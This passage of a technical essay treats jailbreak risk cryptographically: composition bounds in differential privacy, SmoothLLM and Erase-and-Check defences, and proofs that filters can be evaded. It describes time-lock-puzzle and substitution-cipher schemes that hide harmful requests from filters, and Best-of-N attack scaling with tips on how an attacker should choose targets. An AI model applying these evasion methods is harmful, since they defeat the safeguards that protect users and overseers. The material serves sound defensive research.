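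To compare the two, Canetti adds a program called the environment, which represents everything outside the protocol, including other protocols and their users. An earlier definition can be stated using an environment that supplies the inputs before a run and reads the outputs afterwards. Canetti's environment can also exchange information with the attacker at any time during the run, and the protocol is secure only if the environment still can't distinguish it from the ideal process. The simulator has to answer the environment during the run and can't rewind it to change an answer, which rules out the guess-and-restart method.

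A protocol that meets this definition in one run stays secure when run alongside any number of copies of itself and other protocols, even if an attacker coordinates them all. Designers can analyse one run and rely on the theorem to cover the combined runs, but they need different techniques to build such protocols. In *Universally Composable Two-Party and Multi-Party Secure Computation*, Canetti, Lindell and colleagues (2002) used a common reference string, which is data that all the parties share and none of them chose.

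### Differential privacy

A useful statistic has to depend on the data, so publishing one always reveals something. Organisations that publish statistics can still offer a privacy guarantee that weakens at a known rate with each release. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer who sees how many employees are being treated for cancer. If the count rises by one on the day somebody joins the company, the employer can guess that the new employee is being treated, even though the count itself looks harmless. Adding fresh random noise to each day's count would hide the change.

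Differential privacy measures how much protection the noise gives. Call two databases adjacent if they differ only in one person's record. A randomised mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent databases D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, replacing one person's record can raise the probability of an outcome from 10% to at most about 11%. This worst-case bound holds for every database and every person in it, and the probabilities come only from the mechanism's own randomness. For a simple count, a data holder can meet the bound by adding noise to the result from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak. The noise has a standard deviation of about 14.

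If the data holder answers the same question repeatedly with fresh noise, an attacker can average the answers. After 10,000 answers, the standard deviation of the average is 0.14, small enough to reveal the exact count. Each answer on its own still satisfies the definition with ε = 0.1.

Basic composition limits the total loss by guaranteeing that k uses of an (ε, δ)-private mechanism are together (kε, kδ)-private. When δ = 0 and the noise is independent, replacing one record changes the probability of each output by a factor of at most e^ε. The probability of a series of k outputs is the product of their separate probabilities, so it changes by a factor of at most e^(kε). The δ terms add up much as in the union bound.

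Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan (2010), in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, proved a bound that grows more slowly. For any δ′ above zero, k uses are together (ε′, kδ + δ′)-private, where

ε′ = √(2k ln(1/δ′)) · ε + kε(e^ε − 1).

This is called advanced composition. For 100 uses with ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, basic composition gives a total ε of 100 × 0.1 = 10. In the advanced formula, the square root is about 52.6, so the first term is 0.1 × 52.6, or 5.26. The second term is 10 × 0.105, or 1.05, and the total is about 6.3.

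The total loss can be lower than the basic bound because much of the evidence from different outputs usually cancels out. Each output is evidence for or against a particular person's data being in the database, and ε limits its strength in either direction. The loss reaches the basic bound only if all the evidence points the same way as strongly as possible. In Steinke's example with Laplace noise, this requires all k noise values to be positive, which has probability 2⁻ᵏ, or less than one in 10³⁰ for 100 uses. Dwork and colleagues showed that the average loss per use is at most ε(e^ε − 1), or roughly ε² when ε is small. The second term in their formula adds up these averages, and the first allows for chance fluctuations, which grow only with the square root of k.

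Steinke proves a sharper version, in which the second term is kε²/2. The table shows the total ε for different numbers of uses, again with ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶.

| Uses (k) | Basic | Advanced, 2010 | Advanced, sharper version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 158 | 103 |

Basic composition gives the tighter bound for small numbers of uses, up to 34 when compared with the 2010 formula. Neither advanced formula is exact. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives the exact loss for k uses with the same ε and δ. In plots from *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015), the 2010 formula overestimates the loss by about 30–40%.

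Even the lower totals offer little protection after 100 uses. A total of 6.3 allows one person's data to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 550, compared with 22,000 for a total of 10. To keep the total at 1 over 100 uses, a data holder needs a smaller ε for each use. Basic composition allows 0.01 per use, which means noise with a standard deviation of 141 on every count. The 2010 formula allows about 0.018, which reduces the standard deviation to 79 but requires accepting δ′ = 10⁻⁶.

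Both theorems also hold when an attacker chooses each mechanism after seeing the earlier outputs. Dwork and colleagues proved this with a game much like the left-or-right game for encryption. In each round the attacker picks a mechanism and two adjacent databases, for example one with Bob's data and one with junk in its place. The databases can be different each time. A hidden bit, the same in every round, determines which of the two the mechanism uses, and the attacker sees the output. The theorems limit how well the attacker can tell from all k outputs whether Bob's data was ever used. They hold because each mechanism draws fresh noise and its bound covers every pair of adjacent databases. The values of ε, δ and k must be fixed in advance.

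### What δ allows

A small δ can still allow a complete loss of privacy for some people. Suppose a mechanism publishes each person's full record with probability δ, independently of the others. If two databases differ only in Bob's record, their outputs have the same distribution unless Bob's record is published, which happens with probability δ. The mechanism is therefore (0, δ)-private, with the best possible ε. Yet in a database of n people, it exposes δn of them on average.

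With a million people and δ = 10⁻⁶, one release exposes one person on average and has a 63% chance of exposing at least one. Repeating the release 100 times with fresh random choices would expose about 100 people. The expected number of exposures is roughly nkδ for n people and k releases, so δ has to be small enough to account for both. Keeping the expected number at 0.01 over these 100 releases would require δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Dwork and Roth warn in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* that values of δ around 1/n are very dangerous for this reason.

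Dwork and colleagues go further and require δ to be negligible in a security parameter, but they can't require the same of ε. Changing all n records one at a time turns any database into any other of the same size, and multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^(nε) if δ is zero. If ε were far below 1/n, that factor would be close to 1, so the mechanism would give almost the same answers whatever the data, and nobody could learn much from it.

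The δ′ in the worked example describes a much milder failure than publishing a record outright, which Laplace noise never causes. The total privacy loss exceeds 6.3 with probability at most about 10⁻⁶, and it can never exceed 10. Someone who knows only ε and δ can't tell which kind of failure to expect and has to plan for the worse one.

### Privacy budgets

Data holders apply these theorems by setting a privacy budget, which is the largest total loss they will accept, and counting every release against it. Steinke compares this to dividing up money, because spending more of the budget on one statistic makes it more accurate but leaves less for the others. Once the budget is gone, the data holder has to stop answering questions or accept a weaker guarantee. An application that reaches its limit under an AES key can start again with a new key, but a data holder can't reset the budget this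 way because people can't replace their medical histories.

The theorems also cover releases by organisations that are unaware of one another, so no one has to coordinate the noise. But calculating the total privacy loss requires knowing about all the releases. Dwork and colleagues suggest that if Bob expects k releases over his lifetime, he should want both ε and δ to be below 1/k, based on basic composition. Bob is unlikely to know k, and a limit that small on ε would make each statistic much less accurate.

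A jailbreak success rate measured on a benchmark can't replace ε or δ in these theorems, because it is only an average over the test prompts. The benchmark also doesn't set a budget. A developer could count suspected attacks and stop answering at some limit, but without a worst-case bound on each attempt, the developer wouldn't know how much risk had built up.

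## SmoothLLM, a jailbreak defence with a proved bound per prompt

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) proposed SmoothLLM, a jailbreak defence, and derived a formula for the chance that it stops a given prompt. The developer can raise a number in the formula, and under the right conditions the chance of failure falls exponentially as that number grows. This number is probably the closest thing a language model has had to a cryptographer's security parameter.

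Robey and colleagues had a particular attack in mind. An algorithm called GCG could take a request that a model would normally refuse and search for a string of characters, mostly gibberish, that made the model comply when the attacker added it to the end of the prompt. These suffixes worked 98% of the time on Vicuna and about half the time on Llama 2, two open models of the period. They were also fragile, and changing one character in ten at random stopped nearly all of them. SmoothLLM makes use of this fragility:

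1. It makes N copies of the prompt and replaces a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy at random.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. A separate judge program labels each answer as a jailbreak or not.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, the user gets one of them. Otherwise the user gets one of the other answers.

With more than six copies, GCG succeeded less than 1% of the time on both models. The defence only halved the success rate of PAIR on Vicuna and GPT-4. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request in fluent English. The random changes also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%.

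### The vote as a binomial tail

Let s be the chance that an attack survives the random changes in a single copy. Each copy gets its own independent noise, so counting jailbroken copies is like counting heads in N flips of a biased coin. The defence fails if more than half of the flips come up heads:

failure probability = the sum of C(N, j) · sʲ · (1 − s)ᴺ⁻ʲ over every j greater than N/2,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of N. Statisticians call such a sum a binomial tail.

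If the attack survives in 20% of copies, a defence that uses one copy fails 20% of the time. With 11 copies, the attack must survive in at least six to succeed. The chance of exactly six is 462 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8⁵, or 0.97%, and including the chances of seven or more brings the total to about 1.2%. With 101 copies, the failure probability is 8 × 10⁻¹², just below the 10⁻¹¹ needed to keep the risk under 1% over a billion attempts.

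Roughly three extra copies of the prompt halve the failure probability. An extra key bit halves it for a cipher with almost no extra computation, but each extra copy requires running the whole model again.

The vote can also work in the attacker's favour, as the table shows for three values of s.

| Attack survives in | 1 copy | 11 copies | 101 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of copies | 20% | 1.2% | 8 × 10⁻¹² |
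| 40% of copies | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 60% of copies | 60% | 75% | 98% |

Taking a majority vote over more copies makes the more likely outcome even more likely. If an attack has more than a 50% chance of surviving in each copy, raising N (kept odd to avoid ties) therefore weakens the defence. A developer who doesn't know whether that chance is above or below 50% can't tell whether to raise or lower N. Cipher designers don't have this problem, because a longer key never makes guessing easier.

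The formula also depends on the judge. If the judge misses a harmful answer, SmoothLLM can return it to the user, and the formula still counts this as a success for the defence. If the judge never made mistakes, the vote would be unnecessary, because the developer could withhold every answer the judge flagged.

### Which attacks the certificate covers

The formula gives a guarantee only if s is known. Robey and colleagues derive s from an assumption about the suffix. They call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails whenever k or more of its characters change, and works otherwise. (This k is unrelated to key length.) Then s is the chance that the noise changes fewer than k characters of the suffix. For a given k, this chance depends only on the lengths of the prompt and suffix, the number of characters replaced and the size of the alphabet. If k is larger than the number of characters replaced,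 the noise cannot break the attack, so s is 100% and the guarantee is worthless.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna, using GCG and PAIR attacks built from 500 harmful requests. The success rate didn't drop to zero at any particular k. It fell quickly over the first few changed characters and then levelled off. For GCG on Llama 2 with scattered replacements, they fitted the curve

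success rate after i changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376i) + 0.013.

The last term means that about 1.3% of attacks still succeed however many characters change. When the noise replaced one continuous block of characters instead, this floor was 4.3%. PAIR's success rate generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher, because its prompts work through their meaning, which a few typos rarely destroy.

They therefore proposed a weaker assumption. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if, when at least k of its characters change, the attack still works with probability at most ε. A single copy then stops the attack with probability at least

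(1 − ε) × the chance that at least k of the replaced characters fall in the suffix.

In one worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the adversarial suffix, and the noise replaces 24. The fitted curve for attack success drops below the accepted limit, ε = 0.05, when k = 6 suffix characters are changed. On average, 10 of the 24 replacements fall in the suffix, and the chance of at least six is 97.8%. One noisy copy therefore stops the attack with probability at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 93%.

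Kumarappan and Mehrotra recommend 10 copies to reach a target of 95%. Two copies would be enough by their formula, because it counts a tie as a success for the defence. With ten copies, the failure probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ if a badly damaged suffix still has a 5% chance of working, and about 2 × 10⁻⁸, a thousand times lower, under the original assumption that it has no chance (ε = 0).

A more serious problem is that their estimate of ε averages over many prompts, while the binomial formula needs the survival chance of the particular prompt that the attacker sends. If every prompt survives in 5% of copies, the average is 5% and a vote of 11 copies fails about six times in a million. But the average is also 5% if one prompt in 20 survives in every copy and the rest never survive. The vote then fails on 5% of prompts, and adding copies doesn't help, because voting averages out only the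 noise that the defender adds.

A test on newer models suggests that such differences matter. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tried 100 fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources, on six open models. These prompts, such as role-play scenarios, have no separate suffix for the noise to damage. They succeeded 13.3% of the time on average without a defence, and 15.2% of the time with SmoothLLM set to use 10 copies and change 10% of the characters.

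The largest change was on Microsoft's Phi-4, where successful attacks rose from 24 to 38 out of 100. Pratap and colleagues suggest that the noise made the model less likely to refuse. The vote could also have raised the count if some prompts still worked in more than half of the copies. The evidence for any real increase is modest (p ≈ 0.03, uncorrected for the study's many comparisons).

Erase-and-Check, another defence with a proved guarantee, was barely more effective in the same test. It deletes increasing amounts of text from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains, so its guarantee covers harmful requests with a suffix added, up to a fixed length. The prompts succeeded against it 13.2% of the time, whether it deleted up to a tenth of the text or up to half.

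### From one prompt to many attempts

SmoothLLM meets one of the conditions for combining per-attempt bounds, because it draws fresh noise for every attempt. If every prompt the attacker might send has a failure probability of at most f, the union bound limits the aggregate risk over n attempts to nf.

In the worked case with 10 copies, the original assumption gives nf ≈ 0.02 for a million attempts, so the chance of at least one success is at most about 2%. Under the weaker assumption nf is about 20, which tells us nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. SmoothLLM also draws fresh noise for each attempt, so an attacker can retry the same prompt. If each attempt has a 1.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 70%.

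Using more copies would fix both problems if every prompt satisfied the assumption. But unlike differential privacy's guarantee, which covers every pair of adjacent databases, SmoothLLM's covers only prompts that break easily, and an attacker can look for one that doesn't. A prompt that survives in 90% of copies gets past a vote of 11 copies in 99.97% of attempts. The union bound still holds for that attacker, but the developer has used the wrong value of f.

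Robey and colleagues tested one adaptive attack. They ran GCG against a simplified version of SmoothLLM that allows the search to use gradients, then tried the resulting suffixes on the real defence. These were no stronger than ordinary GCG suffixes. The result is some evidence that SmoothLLM works against attackers who keep using suffixes, but not that it works against those who switch to role-play.

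### Whether any defence can bring the probability to zero

SmoothLLM's weakness might be specific to its design. Several theorems address whether any defence could guarantee a tiny p against every prompt.

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) treats jailbreaking as a statistical problem. It divides a prompt into a concept, such as bomb-making, and a query, the wording around it. The model assigns a probability to each possible answer, and a prompt counts as a jailbreak if the total probability of the harmful answers is at least some small threshold, say 1%. If that probability is exactly 1%, an attacker who keeps sampling needs about 100 tries on average to get a harmful answer.

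They make two main assumptions. Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but never impossible, and an attacker can shift the probabilities some distance towards harmful answers by rewording the query. The attacker then finds a jailbreak with probability at least

1 − γ · (1 − Φ(a)),

where Φ(a) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a. The number a rises with the share of possible answers that are harmful and with the distance the attacker can shift the probabilities. The factor γ measures how tightly training has concentrated models in the safe region, relative to an even spread over all possible sets of probabilities. The result is a probability over the models that training might produce, so nobody can use it as p in the union bound.

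Suppose there are about 10,000 possible answers, 150 of them harmful, and the attacker can't shift anything. With a threshold of 1%, a is about 5 and 1 − Φ(a) is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. If γ is 1, nearly every model has a jailbreak. Once γ exceeds about 4 million, the theorem's lower bound is zero. In a space with 10,000 dimensions, models need to be only slightly concentrated for γ to be that large. Shrinking the space's edges by 0.2% reduces its volume by a factor of about 500 million, and models spread evenly over the smaller space would have a γ of about 500 million. Developers use safety training to concentrate models in the safe region, so requiring γ to stay moderate is a strong condition.

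Su and colleagues propose changing training so that safe answers make up a larger share of the possible answers. On a standard set of attacks, their method reduced the attacks' average success rate from 42% to 37%. Their theorem doesn't cover defences outside the model, such as filters.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) considers one type of outside defence, a wrapper that rewrites prompts before the model sees them. Suppose the wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged and turns similar prompts into similar prompts. Suppose also that a risk score rises smoothly along a continuous path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one. The wrapper changes nothing until the score reaches the safety threshold, so by continuity it can't change the prompt exactly at the threshold either, and therefore can't bring every prompt below it.

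They verified the proof by computer, but the conclusion is narrow. It shows only that a borderline prompt, exactly at the threshold, gets through. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also get through, they need a further assumption about how steeply the risk rises. The theorem also assumes that the defence is continuous, so it doesn't apply to a filter that rejects prompts outright, blocking one and passing a near neighbour. Nor does it cover checks on the model's answers, better training or human review.

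### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Filters that reject prompts usually have to run faster and use less computation than the model they protect. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that an attacker can exploit this difference with a time-lock puzzle, which takes a known amount of computation to solve.

The puzzle uses the product of two secret primes. To solve it, one squares a number t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder on division by the product. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. For example, with the primes 7 and 11, squaring 2 ten times gives 2¹⁰²⁴, and the solution is the remainder when this is divided by 77. The maker can replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder on division by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, so the solution is 2⁴ = 16. As far as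 cryptographers know, anyone else has to do all the squarings one after another, so extra machines don't help.

The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key derived from the puzzle's solution, and combines the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string that looks random.
2. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose its words. The attacker has one write an innocent-looking prompt, using the string in place of those numbers.
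3. The filter sees an ordinary prompt and doesn't have time to solve the puzzle.
4. The guarded model works out the string from the prompt's wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it.

The theorem requires innocent prompts varied enough to carry the hidden string, a filter much faster than the model, and a model that carries out step 4. Ball and colleagues show how to modify any model to carry out that step, but they acknowledge that the modified model may behave in a contrived way. They haven't shown that every deployed model can be attacked like this. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes*, goes further than the theorem, but the article also reports a practical attack on ordinary models. Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues wrote forbidden requests in a simple substitution cipher and told the model how to decode them.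 The filters on Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok let the requests through, and the models answered.

The theorem doesn't rule out catching an attacker who sends many prompts with hidden requests. It limits a filter's advantage in telling one such prompt from an innocent one to an inverse polynomial in the security parameter, which isn't negligible in the cryptographic sense. By the hybrid argument, examining n prompts together could multiply that advantage by up to n.

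Ball and colleagues also prove two versions in which the advantage is negligible and the filter can run for any polynomial amount of time. In one, the attacker and the model share a secret key. In the other, the model holds the secret key that matches its public key. Both versions apply to a model built to cooperate with attackers.

A further theorem covers filters that check the model's answers, even filters with more computing power than the model. It defines harm by an oracle, a stand-in for the outside world that neither the model nor the filter can consult. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that they can't consult it because a computable oracle would itself be a filter. The theorem therefore concerns answers whose harm is very hard to recognise in advance, such as a business plan with hidden consequences. It doesn't rule out blocking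 recognisable bomb instructions.

The main theorem on prompt filters assumes that repeated squaring has no shortcut for people who don't know the primes. This is still a conjecture in late 2026, and a large quantum computer would break it. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) describes most such puzzles as relying on work that can't be split among machines. Ananth and Lin (2026), in *Quantum Time-Lock Puzzles in the Quantum Random Oracle Model*, note that classical puzzles can't be built from an idealised hash function alone. This limits how cryptographers can build them but isn't an attack on repeated squaring. Newer puzzles based on lattice problems might withstand quantum computers, though Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof works with those. If someone found a shortcut, the main theorem would lose its support, but the secret-key version would survive because it needs only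 one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

A developer could avoid the main theorem by giving the filter as much computing power as the model. Ball and colleagues object that the developer would then have to make the filter safe too, and might as well use it in place of the model. They conclude that safety has to come from inside the model, through its weights and architecture. Their theorems neither limit how small p could become that way nor provide a method for proving a bound on it.

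## Best-of-N jailbreaking, or many attempts at the same request

Even when nobody can prove a bound on p, researchers can measure how an attack's success grows with the number of attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) did this with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. For each request, a program randomly varied the prompt, sent it to the model and had another model judge the answer. It repeated this until a variation succeeded or it had made 10,000 attempts. The attack was not adaptive, because the program never used the answers to choose the next variation.

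The attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, is the share of requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. When each request was sent once, without variation, 0.6% succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or one in 159, and none succeeded on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With up to 10,000 varied attempts per request, the rates rose to 78% and 50%, and the rate on GPT-4o was 89%. Just 100 attempts were enough for 41% of requests on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for half on GPT-4o, where they cost $9. With up to 7,200 attempts, the attack also succeeded on GPT-4o for 56% of requests sent as images and 71% of those sent as speech recordings.

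On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 attempts with random variations of the prompt succeeded on 24% of the requests, 3.5 times as many as 500 attempts with the unchanged prompt. Success also depended on luck, since a successful prompt worked only about 20% of the time when the researchers sent it again.

For most models, the results roughly fit the curve

−log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b),

with different constants a and b for each model and type of input. When ASR@N is close to 100%, the left side is almost equal to the share of requests that are still unbroken, so that share falls as a power of N. If b is 0.3, for example, making ten times as many attempts halves the left side. A success rate of 50% would then rise to 71%, and after another factor of ten to 84%.

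Hughes and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to predict the success rate after 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

### Requests with unequal chances

If every request had the same p, ASR@N would follow the earlier formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. The unbroken share would then fall exponentially, much faster than any power of N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, plotted the data from Hughes and colleagues separately for each request. Each request followed an exponential curve, and the power law appeared only when they averaged over requests.

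The table shows how averaging over requests with different p slows the growth. In this example, a third of the requests have p = 10%, a third have 1% and a third have 0.1%. The last column gives the result if every request had the average p, 3.7%.

| Attempts per request | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | All requests | Equal p of 3.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% | 31% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 63% | 10% | 58% | 98% |
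| 1,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 63% | 88% | practically 100% |

After 100 attempts, the easy requests have all been jailbroken, so further attempts at them add nothing to ASR@N. Only the hard requests remain, and their chances of success per attempt are far below the average. The chance that all N attempts at a request fail, (1 − p)ᴺ, is a convex function of p, so its average over unequal values of p is never lower than its value at the average p. In any mixture of requests with a given average p, unequal chances can therefore lower ASR@N but never raise it.

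Whether the result is a power law depends on how many requests have a very small p. After N attempts, the unbroken requests are mostly those with p below about 1/N. If the share of requests with p below 1/N shrinks in proportion to N^(−b), so does the unbroken share. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the unbroken share follows N^(−b) for large N if the probability density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it is.

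This also explains why success on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law, an exception in the original data. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the attack succeeded on every request to that model within the available attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise.

They suggest that power laws are common in such tests because benchmark designers deliberately choose tasks with a spread of difficulty, and because researchers take more interest in results that form a neat pattern. The exponent b therefore depends on the model, the attack and the list of requests, so testing the same model on a different list may give a different b.

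### Deriving the exponent from a Beta distribution

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that each request's p comes from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions over values between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1), and its average is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the density is highest near zero, which means that many requests are very hard to break.

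The growth of ASR@N then follows in four steps.

1. A request with success probability p survives N independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ᴺ.
2. To average this over all requests, multiply it by the Beta density and integrate over p. The integrand is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β+N−1).
3. This has the same form as the original density, with β + N in place of β. The integral is therefore a known function, and dividing by the constant that makes the original density integrate to 1 gives

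   1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)],

   where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole.
4. For large N, the second bracket is very close to N^(−α). The first bracket doesn't depend on N, so call it C. Then

   1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−α).

If α and β are both 1, p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the formula in step 3 gives an unbroken share of exactly 1/(N + 1).

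In a simulation, Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4. The average p is 0.4/4.4, or about 9%, but half of the requests have a p below 4% and about 12% have a p below one in 1,000. The constant C is about 1.69. The table compares ASR@N for these requests with what it would be if every request had a p of 9%.

| Attempts per request | Unequal p (α = 0.4, β = 4) | Equal p of 9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
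| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | practically 100% |

An attacker who wants to break 99% of the requests needs about 370,000 attempts at each if the chances are unequal, but only 49 if they are equal. A smaller α means slower growth, because more of the requests have a p near zero. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, contradicting the formula.)

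Under the same model, the chance that the next attempt succeeds after j failures at a request is α/(α + β + j). In the example, this chance starts at 9% and falls to 0.4% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. It falls because each failure is evidence that the request was hard from the start, not because the request becomes harder. A claim of near-certain success requires a minimum chance of success on each attempt, and the 9% average is not such a minimum.

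The Beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds if it is tried enough times. Some requests may never succeed, for example because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues allow for a share π of requests with p exactly zero, in which case ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. No finite test can distinguish these requests from ones with a p of one in a billion.

### How well the forecasts work

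SABER needs only a small test. In the main experiment, Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts at each of the 159 HarmBench requests and estimated α from the number of successes per request. They then scaled up the result from n = 100 attempts to a larger N:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

With α = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts multiplies the share of requests not yet jailbroken by about 0.4, so a share of 26% after 100 attempts falls to about 10% after 1,000.

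The tests covered three attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, each with two automated judges. Predictions of ASR@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, and the largest error was about 6 points. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points on average. It estimates each request's p from that request's own 100 attempts and then applies the formula for independent attempts. If all 100 attempts fail, this method sets p to zero and predicts that the request will never succeed, although its true p could easily be 1%.

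The tests also compared the random variation used by Hughes and colleagues with ADV-LLM, a language model trained to write adversarial suffixes. With a single attempt per request on GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM had the higher success rate. Random variation overtook it at 15 attempts, and after 1,000 attempts it had succeeded on 93% of the requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. A developer who compared them only on single attempts would have wrongly concluded that ADV-LLM was the greater threat from a persistent attacker.

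Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already used the Beta distribution in this way. They also explained why fitting a straight line to the logarithms, as Hughes and colleagues did, can give inaccurate results. An ordinary line fit ignores that the measured values of ASR@N at different N have related errors, because they all come from the same attempts, and that some values are much more precise than others. A power law may also hold only at large N, in which case a line fitted to small N has the wrong slope. When the number of attempts is limited, they recommend using more of them on the requests that have proved hardest, because those determine the success rate at large N.

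Kazdan and colleagues explicitly assume, as SABER does, that each request has a fixed probability p of success per attempt and that attempts are independent. This excludes adaptive attackers, who can raise p from one attempt to the next, so a forecast based on random attempts may be far too low for them.

### One request tried many times or many requests tried once

ASR@N describes repeated attempts at each request. A developer who wants to know whether anyone will get any harmful answer needs a different formula. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues consider a stream of N messages, where a share r are attacks and the rest are harmless messages that cannot produce a jailbreak.

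If each attack targets a newly chosen request, it succeeds with the average probability α/(α + β), whatever happened to earlier attacks on other requests. The chance of at least one success is then

1 − (1 − r · α/(α + β))ᴺ.

Feng and colleagues leave r out of their version of this formula, which is therefore correct only when every message is an attack.

If all the attacks target the same request, they share one value of p. When the expected number of attacks, rN, is large, the chance of at least one success is approximately

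1 − C · (rN)^(−α).

Suppose that one message in 10,000 is an attack, so a million messages contain about 100. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the chance of at least one success is 99.99% if each attack targets a different request, 99.5% if there are ten attempts at each of ten requests, and only 74% if all the attacks target the same request. The expected number of successes is about nine in every case. When all the attacks have the same target, the successes cluster, because attacks succeed many times if the request is easy to jailbreak and never if it is very hard.

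An attacker who would accept any harmful answer should therefore give up on a request after enough failures and try another, much as an attacker looking for weak keys should move on from a strong one. An attacker who wants instructions for one particular weapon can't switch. Having a million different people ask for those instructions doesn't help much either, because they all face roughly the same p, apart from differences in wording and skill. For this kind of harm, the formula for a single request estimates the risk better, using that request's p if anyone has measured it.

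The two formulas depend on opposite ends of the distribution. The very hard requests determine how slowly ASR@N approaches 100%. When the requests keep changing, the result depends on the average p, and the easiest requests contribute most to that average. (Anthropic's forecasts of rare failures also concentrate on the largest probabilities.) If developers have trained a model hardest against the most dangerous requests, the first successful jailbreak in a mixed stream will probably be for a less serious request.

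### Power law or exponential at large N

In 2026, researchers disagreed about whether the power law continues. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, sampled answers from Llama and OLMo models on AdvBench, another list of harmful requests, and on other benchmarks. With plain requests, the unbroken share fell as a power of the number of samples. When they added adversarial strings from GCG or a similar attack, it fell faster, and they fitted a power law multiplied by an exponential:

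1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN).

Their explanation is that a strong attack can raise the minimum value of p. Some requests are almost perfectly safe without the added string, and these produce the power law. If the string gives every request at least some minimum chance m of producing a harmful answer, the unbroken share can be no larger than (1 − m)ᴺ. The outcome also depended on the strength of the model. Under attack, the unbroken share for a small Llama model fell much faster than a power law, while a stronger OpenAI model still followed one.

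If the floor m were 1%, about 300 attempts would give a 95% chance of breaking even the hardest request. Without a floor, an attacker could fail to break some requests even with as many attempts as they could practically make.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) rejects both parts of this description, the fixed power law and the change to an exponential. Biroli attacked open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding random noise to the numerical representation of the prompt. The main tests used up to 400 AdvBench requests. One set of attempts used 100 variations of each request with 300 answers per variation, and another used 10,000 variations with one answer each.

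The exponent kept changing as N grew. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the local slope of the curve rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred. Biroli explains this with a model in which the logarithm of p roughly follows a normal distribution. In that model, requests with an extremely small p are rarer than under a Beta distribution, so the unbroken share falls a little faster with every increase in N. This would fit the original experiment, where the power law underestimated the highest success rates.

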